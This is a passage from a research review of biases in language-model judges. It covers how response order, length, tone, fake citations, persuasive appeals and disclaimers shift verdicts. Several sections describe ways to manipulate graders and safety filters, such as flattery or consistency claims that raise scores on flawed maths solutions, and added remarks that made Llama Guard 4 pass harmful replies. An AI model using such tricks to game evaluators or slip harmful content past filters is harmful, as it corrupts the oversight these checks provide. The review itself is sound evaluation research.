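Position bias also depends on the material being judged. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) examined the pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict when the order was swapped. It favoured the first slot in 97% of them when comparing how easy school texts were to read, and in 3% when comparing student essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one slot only slightly on MT-Bench in the test by Norman and colleagues, but *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected its verdict. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. Researchers therefore have to measure position bias on the material and prompt layout they are using, since a correction from another benchmark could be in the wrong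 direction.

Like other cues, order mostly changes verdicts when the two texts are close in quality. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept 96% of its verdicts on the school texts that people had rated furthest apart, but 66% on those rated closest. Brocai and Becker argue that such changes have little effect on a ranking, because mistakes about texts of nearly equal quality barely alter it. Their extreme case is Gemma-3-4B, which kept only 22% of its verdicts on the school texts. Its ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.68, about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano (0.69), which kept 78%. This is a good defence of leaderboards, which combine many comparisons, but it helps less with a debate, which ends in a single verdict.

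### Length in newer judges

The clearest evidence on length comes from two sets of response pairs in *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one response was a complete answer and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that scores on length alone should choose the longer response in both sets, while one that scores on content should choose it only in the second.

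All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, but they disagreed about padding. The study measured each judge's preference for padding as the share of pairs in which it preferred the padded version minus the share in which it preferred the original. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version at −0.12, but this is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so the reversal is tentative. A single model wrote all the padding, and judges might react differently to padding written by a person.

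Norman and colleagues are more optimistic. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and inferred that verbosity bias has become much less of a practical concern. Yet the two judges that most strongly preferred padded answers in the other study, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 0.001 and 0.0025 on this measure. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Benchmark answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge that favors padding can show no correlation if the longer answers happen to be worse. The padded pairs vary length while holding the facts fixed, which makes them better evidence of bias. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used only one rubric and one measure of length.

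Judges also prefer longer responses in other settings. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle both images and text were swayed more by wordier versions of the same response than by changes in response order. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of the extra words may have added facts, so the 74% is not a measure of bias alone.

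### What the standard corrections leave uncorrected

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if a response won in both orders and otherwise declared a tie. They also suggested assigning the order at random, which needs only one judgment per pair. This cancels the overall bias across many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

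Declaring ties can discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* tested this rule on LLMBar, a benchmark where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the right answer fell by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, because a tie counts as an error when one response is clearly better.

Swapping the order of the responses also doesn't correct for length bias. A judge that always prefers the longer response will choose it in both orders and so appear consistent. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found in *Opening LLM Judges* that averaging over both orders lowered the accuracy of 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias had sometimes led the judges away from the longer, worse answer, and averaging removed that effect.

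Judges can also be allowed to call two responses equal. In experiments by Zarei and colleagues, this option did not reliably help on its own. When the judges gave an overall preference, it increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. It worked better when the judges also analyzed each summary in writing, criterion by criterion, before choosing. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. Nobody checked whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

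One of the two forms of length control is to equalise the texts themselves. Zarei and colleagues did this with a program that counted words and sent each summary back to the model that wrote it until the summary was close to 10% of the article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. But rewriting can change what a summary says, and summaries of equal length can still contain different facts. In the best version of their protocol, the order of the summaries still affected 43% of verdicts on informativeness in the median setting, compared with 4% of verdicts on fluency.

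The other form, which *Judging the Judges* credits to Dubois and colleagues, leaves the texts unchanged and adjusts the win rate for length afterwards. This can remove credit that a longer response deserved for saying more. The adjusted win rate also describes a whole set of comparisons, so it does not correct individual verdicts.

### Locating the biases inside a judge

Researchers can also look for these biases in the judge's internal computation. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the internal activity of 41 open-weight judges as they reached a verdict. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also halved the bias on others, which suggests a fairly general mechanism.

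Length bias corresponded to a particular direction in the judges' activations. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. This did not make the judges more accurate, as their agreement with human labels stayed the same.

Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a judge's activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that would not, their predictor ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This could save developers from judging every pair twice, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the activations cause the flip. Neither study used harm words, so it is unknown whether an accusation acts through any of the same components.

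### A fair test of an accusation

Early studies found that language-model judges favoured sides that spoke later in a debate. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, balanced their debates so that each side spoke last equally often and deserved to win equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour of the motion 61% of the time when that side spoke last and 33% when its opponent did. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates among four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke later. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker may seem more convincing because nobody gets to reply.

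Later work does not establish whether the last word helps an accuser, or by how much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements, at least in the three pairings where debate helped. Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tended to favor the first speaker, the opposite of GPT-3.5. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Experimenters can't always swap the texts to control for order, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it answers. They can instead balance which side speaks last, as Liu and colleagues did.

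Length can also bias the judging of debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes an initial difficulty in distinguishing better debate protocols from the judge's preference for longer arguments.

A fair test therefore needs a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Suppose debater A ends with "The other response gives advice that could seriously hurt someone." A suitable control is "The other response gives advice on the question asked above", which also has ten words and refers to the same response. The table shows how often A might win under each condition. (The numbers are invented.)

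| Last sentence of A's text | A speaks first | A speaks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Neutral sentence | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Accusation | 59% | 57% | 58% |

Compared with no extra sentence, the accusation appears to add 8 percentage points. But the neutral sentence adds 3, so only 5 points come from the accusation's content. When A speaks last, the apparent gain is 11 points, but any sentence in that position would have produced nearly half of it. Averaging over both orders without the neutral condition would still attribute all 8 points to the accusation.

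Any one neutral sentence may itself affect the judgment, so using several is safer. The comparison is clearest when the accusation gives no reason. If the accusation gives a reason the judge can check, the neutral sentence matches its length but not its information, and some of the 5 points may be justified.

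## Authority and emotional tone

Accusations often sound angry, and they often appeal to somebody else's expertise ("any toxicologist would be horrified"). A neutral sentence of the same length and in the same position has neither feature. If a judge model penalizes anger or favors appeals to expertise, either feature could change its verdict regardless of the accusation's merits.

*Authority bias* is a judge's tendency to rate a response higher because it cites or claims an authoritative source, regardless of the evidence. *BiasScope* (2026) extends the term to stock phrases such as "studies show". *Sentiment bias* is a tendency to rate a response higher or lower because of its emotional tone. A verdict that changes when a citation or the tone changes is weaker evidence of bias than one that changes with the order of the responses, because a real reference gives readers something to check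 and a rude explanation may be less useful than a polite one.

### The CALM experiments

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad measurement of authority and emotional-tone biases. The researchers ran their test suite, CALM, which covers twelve biases, on six judges of the time. To test authority bias, they used 150 user questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4 Turbo invented a book reference, web address or quotation from a famous person to suit an answer, and the researchers inserted it into that answer. In the paper's examples, the fake source supports the worse answer.

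The tone experiment used mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each, one better than the other, and then rewrote them to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The judges compared each rewritten answer with the original version of the other answer.

Ye and colleagues measured the *robustness rate*, the share of all verdicts that stay the same after the cue is added. Any changed verdict lowers this rate, including one that goes from wrong to right, which the flip rate leaves out.

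With fake citations, the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 66% for GPT-3.5 to 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the changes were noise, because the judges repeated only 86% to 93% of their verdicts on unaltered prompts of this kind. Subtracting that noise leaves about 24 changed verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5, 14 for GPT-4o, 13 for Qwen2 72B, 9 for GLM-4, 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 for GPT-4 Turbo. Web addresses had the smallest effect on every judge.

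Emotional tone had a much larger effect, but only on the better answer. Noise explains very little of this effect, because the judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on these questions when no cue was added. The table gives robustness rates in percent.

| Judge | Better answer cheerful | Better answer sad | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Worse answer angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
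| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68 | 27 | 37 | 25 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 34 | 24 | 36 | 99 |
| GLM-4 | 77 | 31 | 38 | 27 | 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 97 |
| Qwen2 72B | 73 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 93 |

The overall scores obscure most of this effect because they average the results for an emotional tone in the better answer and in the worse one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published robustness to sentiment is 66%, but it kept only about a quarter of its verdicts when the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful. It kept 97% when the worse answer sounded that way, because a judge that penalizes emotional prose would only rate that answer lower.

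GPT-3.5 looks the steadiest, and Ye and colleagues cite it as evidence that more advanced models are not always more reliable. But Lukassen and colleagues point out that CALM always showed the better answer first. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first answer in the 2023 MT-Bench tests, so position bias may explain part of its steadiness.

In one of CALM's examples, two answers explain why the word "laughter" would not be on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the more formal one. After the rewrite, that answer scolded the reader and ended "Get it right!" The judge still called it more technically precise, but found its tone off-putting and chose the other. (It also praised both answers as correct, although both place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet.)

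That verdict is not clearly an error. The judges were told to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, and many people would rather not get angry answers from a reference tool. In CALM's example of a frustrated tone, the answer laments the cruelty of reality while comparing two decimals, which a human marker might also penalise. Without human ratings of the same rewritten pairs, nobody can say how much of the effect is bias.

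### What later tests confirmed and overturned

Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's tests in October 2026, with the better answer first in only half of the items. They found that the five 2026 chat models reacted to tone and citations at least as much as the 2024 judges had, but had almost stopped reacting to position. The typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, also reacted strongly to tone. The typical one chose the better answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time after that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. Tone also overturned verdicts that these models had given with high confidence, whereas most other cues mainly changed close verdicts.

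The rerun also adds to the doubt that the rewrites changed only tone. Differences between items accounted for 90% of the variation in the chat models' flips, so some rewrites flipped nearly every judge and others almost none. CALM's two answers already differ in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can make the clearer one less clear. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that measuring how much of the effect is due to tone would require rewrites that keep clarity fixed.

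Their result on citations contradicts CALM's account, in which fake sources make judges favour an answer. The typical decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% with one on the worse answer and 41% with one on the better answer, so a citation made it less likely to choose an answer. The 2026 chat models were also biased when the citation was on the better answer, which suggests that citations had the same effect on them. This may be good judgment, since the sources were invented and some were implausible. A test with genuine references would settle whether it is. Judges may also respond differently to a simple claim of expertise. In *The Silent Judge*, they favoured answers tagged as an expert's.

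*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges and reports much smaller effects. The flip rate for citations was 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.6% for o4-mini and 28.2% for GPT-3.5. The rates for tone were 5.5%, 8.3% and 22.3%. Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to grade, reached 51.4% for tone.

But Zhou and colleagues put the cue only on the worse answer, so a judge biased against emotional prose or references would pass their test easily. CALM's results for the same placement were similar, with at most 13% of verdicts changing. Both studies found that strong judges seldom favor an emotional tone, but Zhou and colleagues' design cannot show whether judges penalize it.

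Tone may matter less when a judge scores one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a negative tone barely changed the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave in any of nine subject areas, while a negative authority cue lowered its scores for answers to medical questions by 1.25 points. This is only one small model, but it would make sense for tone to matter most when a judge compares two acceptable answers and has little else to base its choice on.

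### Praise, pleading and claims of support

The writer of a response can also address the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of doing this on mathematics problems, where rhetoric should not affect the score. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to questions from six benchmarks, and people checked them. Fourteen judge models then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence.

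Hwang and colleagues report detailed results for four of the judges. For three of them, the table shows the average change across the six benchmarks as a percentage of the original score, including benchmarks where the score fell.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Identity | Says that a model which values logic will naturally agree | +4.6 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
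| Reciprocity | Asks for the writer's effort to count | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Pity | Pleads difficult circumstances | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Consistency | Says that the grader has approved such reasoning before | +4.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Authority | Says that a mathematics expert checked the solution | +4.6 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Majority | Says that about 93% of people agree | +0.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 |

Hwang and colleagues' averages look more alarming because they include only the cases in which a score rose. By that measure, pity raised scores by 0.9%, although it lowered them in 17 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Consistency raised them by 3.6% and authority by 2.5%. They conclude that every judge is vulnerable, which is true in that at least one appeal worked on each. But only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark raised GPT-4o's score, so a student who picked an appeal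 at random would more likely have lost marks with that judge.

The gains were also small in absolute terms. The largest in the detailed results, 8%, raised GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. The bigger problem was that GPT-3.5 already scored wrong solutions at about 4 out of 5 without any persuasive sentence. The baseline had no added sentence, so part of any gain could come from the extra text. The differences between techniques are better evidence that the sentence's content mattered.

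Combining appeals had a larger effect. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, appeals to consistency and identity together raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, Hwang and colleagues told this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, which reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive language appeared in its reasoning.

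They also had Qwen2.5 14B compare 100 pairs of solutions, with a persuasive sentence in only one solution of each pair. With a tie counted as half a win, the claim of consistency raised that solution's win rate by about 3 points, the expert's approval also raised it by about 3, and pity lowered it by about 2.

None of the seven techniques that Hwang and colleagues tested involves condemning anything. Flattery and identity praise the grader, pity and reciprocity plead with it, and the other three claim outside support for the solution. Even in the pairwise test, every added sentence supported its own solution rather than attacking the other one. The study therefore included no accusations, such as "A mathematics expert found a serious error in the other solution." Its results can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of one, since a judge that responds little to praise may still respond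 strongly to an accusation.

### Emotion induced in the model

Condemnation does appear in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a study that changed the model's own emotional state, or at least its imitation of one. The study either prompted the model to simulate a feeling or steered it by adding a pattern associated with an emotion to its internal activations as it wrote. Most of the work used Qwen3 4B, a small model that reasons before answering, with checks on other models of up to 70 billion parameters.

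The models read short moral scenarios, such as a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about the act. Tak and colleagues defined condemnation in scenario $v$ as the average of two of these ratings:

$$\text{Condemnation}_v = \frac{1}{2}\left(S_{v,\text{wrongness}} + S_{v,\text{punishment}}\right)$$

Disgust increased condemnation under both methods. The models still condemned acts more strongly when they judged them more harmful, so disgust mostly made them harsher toward all acts. In a judge that must label texts safe or unsafe, this shift would matter most for borderline texts.

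Steering Qwen3 towards anger led it to recommend harsher punishment in cases of negligence and other wrongdoing. This result was less stable, and in some models the effect of steering shrank, vanished or reversed when the researchers switched off reasoning. Steering towards anger also made Qwen3 more generous to people in financial hardship, whereas anger makes human subjects less generous. Tak and colleagues suggest that their "anger" may include moral outrage, in which case it would represent ordinary bad temper poorly.

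Their test of stereotyping is more relevant to accusations. In one case, a professor accuses a student of adding a passage to an exam after getting it back. Two facts support each side, and the text also includes a prejudicial detail, such as the student being on academic probation. Neither anger nor sadness made Qwen3 rely more on the prejudicial detail. The accusation appeared in every version, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect.

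All of this concerns a judge deliberately put into an emotional state. The prompting method in particular may measure how models predict an emotional person would behave. After a prompt inducing even mild fear, Qwen3 never chose to gamble, a more extreme response than frightened people show. The study doesn't show that reading someone else's disgusted or angry words would put a judge into a similar state.

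### A sympathetic defendant

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put the emotional material in the case and did not alter the model. They repeated an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes trial. Half of the judges read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. The others read about one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Precedent favoured upholding the conviction in half of the cases and reversing it in the rest. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, which was whether a conviction required him to have directed his aid specifically at the crimes.

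The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o on the same case 25 times in each of the four conditions. It upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Precedent did affect GPT-4o, which was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when precedent favoured reversal. GPT-4o and the human judges differed most when precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o then upheld the conviction every time, while the human judges did so 40% of the time. Other models gave largely the same results.

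Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and asked it to take sympathy into account. In its responses, the model described the defendant's good works as irrelevant. Sympathy still had no significant effect on the verdicts, but the instruction unintentionally removed the effect of precedent.

The experiment used a single case, and 100 runs of one model can't be treated as the decisions of 100 different judges. Where precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs, which left little room for sympathy to make a difference. Posner and Saran also concede that remorse could arguably bear on a defendant's intent.

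A difference in tasks may explain why GPT-4o was unaffected here but changed three-quarters of its verdicts in CALM when the better answer was made angry. CALM asked which of two texts was the better response, so tone was part of what GPT-4o was judging, whereas Posner and Saran asked a legal question and varied facts about a person. GPT-4o's response to pleas of hardship in the mathematics experiment is consistent with both results, since emotional appeals did not help the side that made them in any of the three experiments and sometimes hurt it.

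### An angry answer and an angry accusation

Suppose two models, A and B, advise a user on storing petrol. Model A might give its advice angrily ("For the last time, keep it out of the kitchen!"), or it might give its advice calmly and then angrily criticize B's response ("That other answer is a disgrace and will burn somebody's house down."). A's text contains anger in both cases, but it makes a claim about B's response only in the second.

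CALM, the 2026 rerun and Zhou and colleagues' tests all cover the first version, in which the emotional tone is in the answer being judged. They suggest A would often lose if its answer was otherwise better. They don't measure what happens to B in the second version, where the judge may mark A down for the outburst, B down for the alleged danger, or both.

If both happen, they can partly cancel out. An experiment can separate them by varying the tone and the accusation independently, with sentences of equal length. The invented numbers below illustrate how often A might win.

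| A's last sentence | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| About the topic | 50% | 38% |
| Accuses B | 56% | 44% |

The accusation raised A's share of wins by 6 points at either level of anger, and the anger lowered it by 12. A researcher who compared only the angry accusation with the calm remark about the topic would see a fall of 6 points and might wrongly conclude that accusations backfire. With real judges, the effect of an accusation might also depend on its tone, since an angry accusation could seem more urgent than a calm one, or less credible.

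The closest evidence on the second version comes from Basta and colleagues, who found that stronger wording seldom helped users who disputed a model's answer. But those users were forcefully disputing facts in the model's own answers. They weren't angry or alleging harm, and the models weren't judging between two other answers.

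## Disclaimers, apologies and warnings inside the response

A response may also open with an apology, warn that its advice could hurt somebody, or end with a lecture on the subject. A judge might treat such a remark as a sign of care and rate the response safer, or treat it as an admission and rate the response more dangerous. Experiments have found both reactions.

The lenient reaction also seems to occur in ordinary testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages. Human annotators most often disagreed with the model judge because it accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The judge accepted the answer as factual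 and pointed to its "warning". The human annotator thought the answer's tone and detail endorsed the test despite the warning.

That doesn't prove the warning caused the verdict. The Canadian annotators, who covered Cantonese, noted that the judge accepted responses that encouraged malicious ideas as long as they gave no detailed steps, so a laxer standard may explain the verdict instead.

### An apology in front of the same text

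Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on the same responses with and without an apology. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Responses from five models formed 2,303 pairs, half of them on child sexual abuse. Each judge compared two responses to a prompt and chose the safer one or a tie.

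The study used five cues. The researchers put a stock apology in front of a response, credited the response to Wikipedia and an invented source, added a closing offer of further help, reworded the response at greater length, or swapped the order of the two responses. They ran two tests with each cue:

- In the *tie test*, the judge compared a response with a copy of itself that carried the cue, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the cued copy minus the percentage for the original.
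- In the *win-rate test*, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the cue to every response from one of them. The score is the win-rate shift, averaged over cueing each model in turn.

The results for every cue except order are averages over both orders of the responses. A negative figure in the table means that the judge was biased against the cue or, in the last column, towards the second response.

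| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate shift | Fake source, tie test | Fake source, win-rate shift | Order, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −10 | −3 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −4 | −7 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −7 | −5 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −16 | −5 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | −19 | 0 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
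| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 means that it chose the apologetic copy over an otherwise identical text at least 97% of the time. The median judge scored 48. When the responses came from different models, the apology had a much smaller effect, with a median shift of 6 points and a maximum of 15. Noise doesn't explain shifts of that size, because no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points on a second run. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on that run, but those changes mostly cancelled out.

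Command R reacted the opposite way. Its scores for the apology and the fake source are almost the same in both tests. Both cues put a stock phrase at the start of the response, so Command R may have penalised the added phrase regardless of its content. The other judges must have responded to the content, since most of them favoured the apology and penalised the source. A neutral opening sentence would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

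Order changed win rates more than the apology did for seven of the 11 judges, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Length had almost no effect between different models (2 points at most), and in the tie test the judges that reacted strongly to padding preferred the shorter copy. The fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points and never raised them. In the 2026 rerun of CALM, a citation also made judges less likely to choose an answer.

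Agreement with human raters was no guide to which judges would resist the apology. Command R Plus, which barely reacted to it, agreed with the raters on 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure. Llama 3 70B had the highest, 71%, and its apology shift was 6 points. (Cohere makes Command R Plus and employs both researchers, though it also makes Command R, which did badly.)

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a majority vote among Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. This jury was steadier than most single judges but still favoured apologies. A vote can cancel opposite biases, such as Llama's preference for the first response and Sonnet's for the second, but not a preference that two of the three models share.

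### Why the two tests differ so much

The tie test detects even a slight preference for apologies, while the win-rate test detects one only when it outweighs some other difference between the responses.

Suppose a judge forms an impression $d$ of how much safer response A is than response B, and an apology adds $\beta$ to A's side. If the judge never calls a tie, it picks A whenever $d + \beta > 0$. For two copies of the same text, $d$ is zero, so any positive $\beta$ wins every time. For responses from different models, the apology changes the verdict only where A was behind by less than $\beta$:

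$$\text{win-rate shift} = 100 \cdot P(-\beta < d < 0)$$

If the models are evenly matched and $d$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of 15 points corresponds to a $\beta$ of about $0.39\sigma$, and a shift of 6 points to about $0.15\sigma$. One moderate bias could therefore produce both of GPT-4 Turbo's scores. Real judges could call a tie, so $\beta$ also had to be large enough to make the two copies seem different.

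The scales also differ. The tie test runs up to 100, while the averaged win-rate shift can't exceed 50 if a tie counts as half a win. The two models' starting win rates add up to 100%, which leaves an average of 50 points to gain. Some of the original responses were probably apologetic refusals, and another apology does little for a response that has already won.

The smaller figures are the relevant ones for a leaderboard that compares different models. The tie test is a better guide when a developer uses a judge to choose among several drafts from one model, because those drafts may be nearly alike, and an apology could then determine the judge's choice in many cases.

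Not every preference for the apologetic copy is necessarily a mistake. Readers at least learn from an apology that something is wrong with what follows, and a judge might reasonably break a tie on that basis. But the judges had instructions to call a tie when two responses were equally safe, and this apology was insincere, since the response continued anyway. The human raters compared only the unaltered pairs, so nobody knows how often people would have preferred the apologetic copy.

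### Fixed remarks around an unchanged reply

*Safer or Luckier?* asked judges to compare replies, but filters and safety benchmarks more often use judges to decide whether a single reply is safe. One way to test such judges is to have a model rewrite each reply in another style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that one restyling raised the rate at which a judge missed harmful replies by 24 percentage points, while another slightly improved accuracy. However, rewriting can change a reply's content as well as its style.

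Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by placing fixed text before or after a reply and leaving the reply itself unchanged. They took 600 replies from public records of attempts to make four older models answer harmful requests. The model had complied in half of them and refused in the other half. A simple keyword program and seven model judges ruled on each reply. Two of the model judges were purpose-built filters, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. GPT-4o-mini counted as two of the seven because it ran under two sets of instructions.

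Remarks that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising, had small effects. They overturned 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini under general instructions, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other model judges. The first two judges, the weakest, had noise floors of 0.5% and 0.3%. Excluding one remark that the researchers attached only to refusals raises these two judges' averages to about 2.5% and 1.9%. No tone-only remark made a judge significantly more lenient towards harmful replies under McNemar's test after correction for the number of tests, so the evidence for a lenient effect is only suggestive. Some remarks that added a claim had larger effects, and one led Llama Guard 4 to pass 12% of the harmful replies it had previously caught.

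Both studies used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the earlier one, an apology shifted its win rates by 12 points, so newer judges can't fully explain the smaller effects here. The task probably matters more, because most of the harmful replies were clear cases, which left little room for a remark to change the verdict. Without a remark, GPT-4o-mini labeled 97% of them unsafe and Llama Guard 4 labeled 92% unsafe.

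Instructions also help. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only usable harmful content, tone-only remarks overturned about 0.1% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies, compared with 2.5% under the general instructions. The general instructions already said that a disclaimer doesn't make harmful detail safe, so that instruction alone isn't always enough. Other current evaluations use similar instructions. The judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) says to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer, not a refusal. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), whose instructions say that warnings do not make harmful assistance safe, matched an author's labels on 98.6% of 624 responses. This agreement is high, but it is only weak evidence about disclaimers in particular, because the study didn't add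 or remove them.

A disclaimer could also make a judge stricter. When a disclaimer was added to the start of replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 ruled 10 harmful replies unsafe that it had passed without one, and no verdict changed from unsafe to safe. The signed verdict shift is +3.3 points, but the flip rate is zero because it counts only changes to verdicts that were initially correct.

The clearest case was a closing remark that warned readers the information was dangerous. With this warning added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 of the 23 harmful replies it had missed, a shift of +5.3 points. GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 it had missed, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither judge changed any verdict from unsafe to safe.

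This closing remark is the closest either study comes to a response that labels itself harmful, and the judges treated it as an admission. They were right to, because the replies were harmful. A separate question, and the most important one for harm labels, is whether they would also condemn a harmless answer that ended the same way.

### Refusals made to sound dangerous

The reverse test in *Style Over Substance* comes closest to answering it. The researchers added one of three texts to the 300 refusals. Two of the texts described danger. One was a closing lecture saying that requests of this kind can lead to real harm and violence, and the other was an opening phrase naming weapons, explosives and hurting people as the subject of the request. The third text only announced the requested information, which the refusal then did not give.

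The table gives flip rates from safe to unsafe, in percent.

| Judge | Noise floor | Lecture on danger | Dangerous subjects named | False promise of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore tone | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
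| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

No model judge changed more than 2.3% of its verdicts. The keyword program, which shows how a judge would behave if it read only the surface wording, changed all 287 of its correct verdicts when a refusal began with the false promise. The highest rate for danger framing, 2.3% for GPT-4o-mini, comes from 6 refusals out of about 260, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%. Under the five-point margin that Lukassen and colleagues use, none of the model judges' results would count as a bias.

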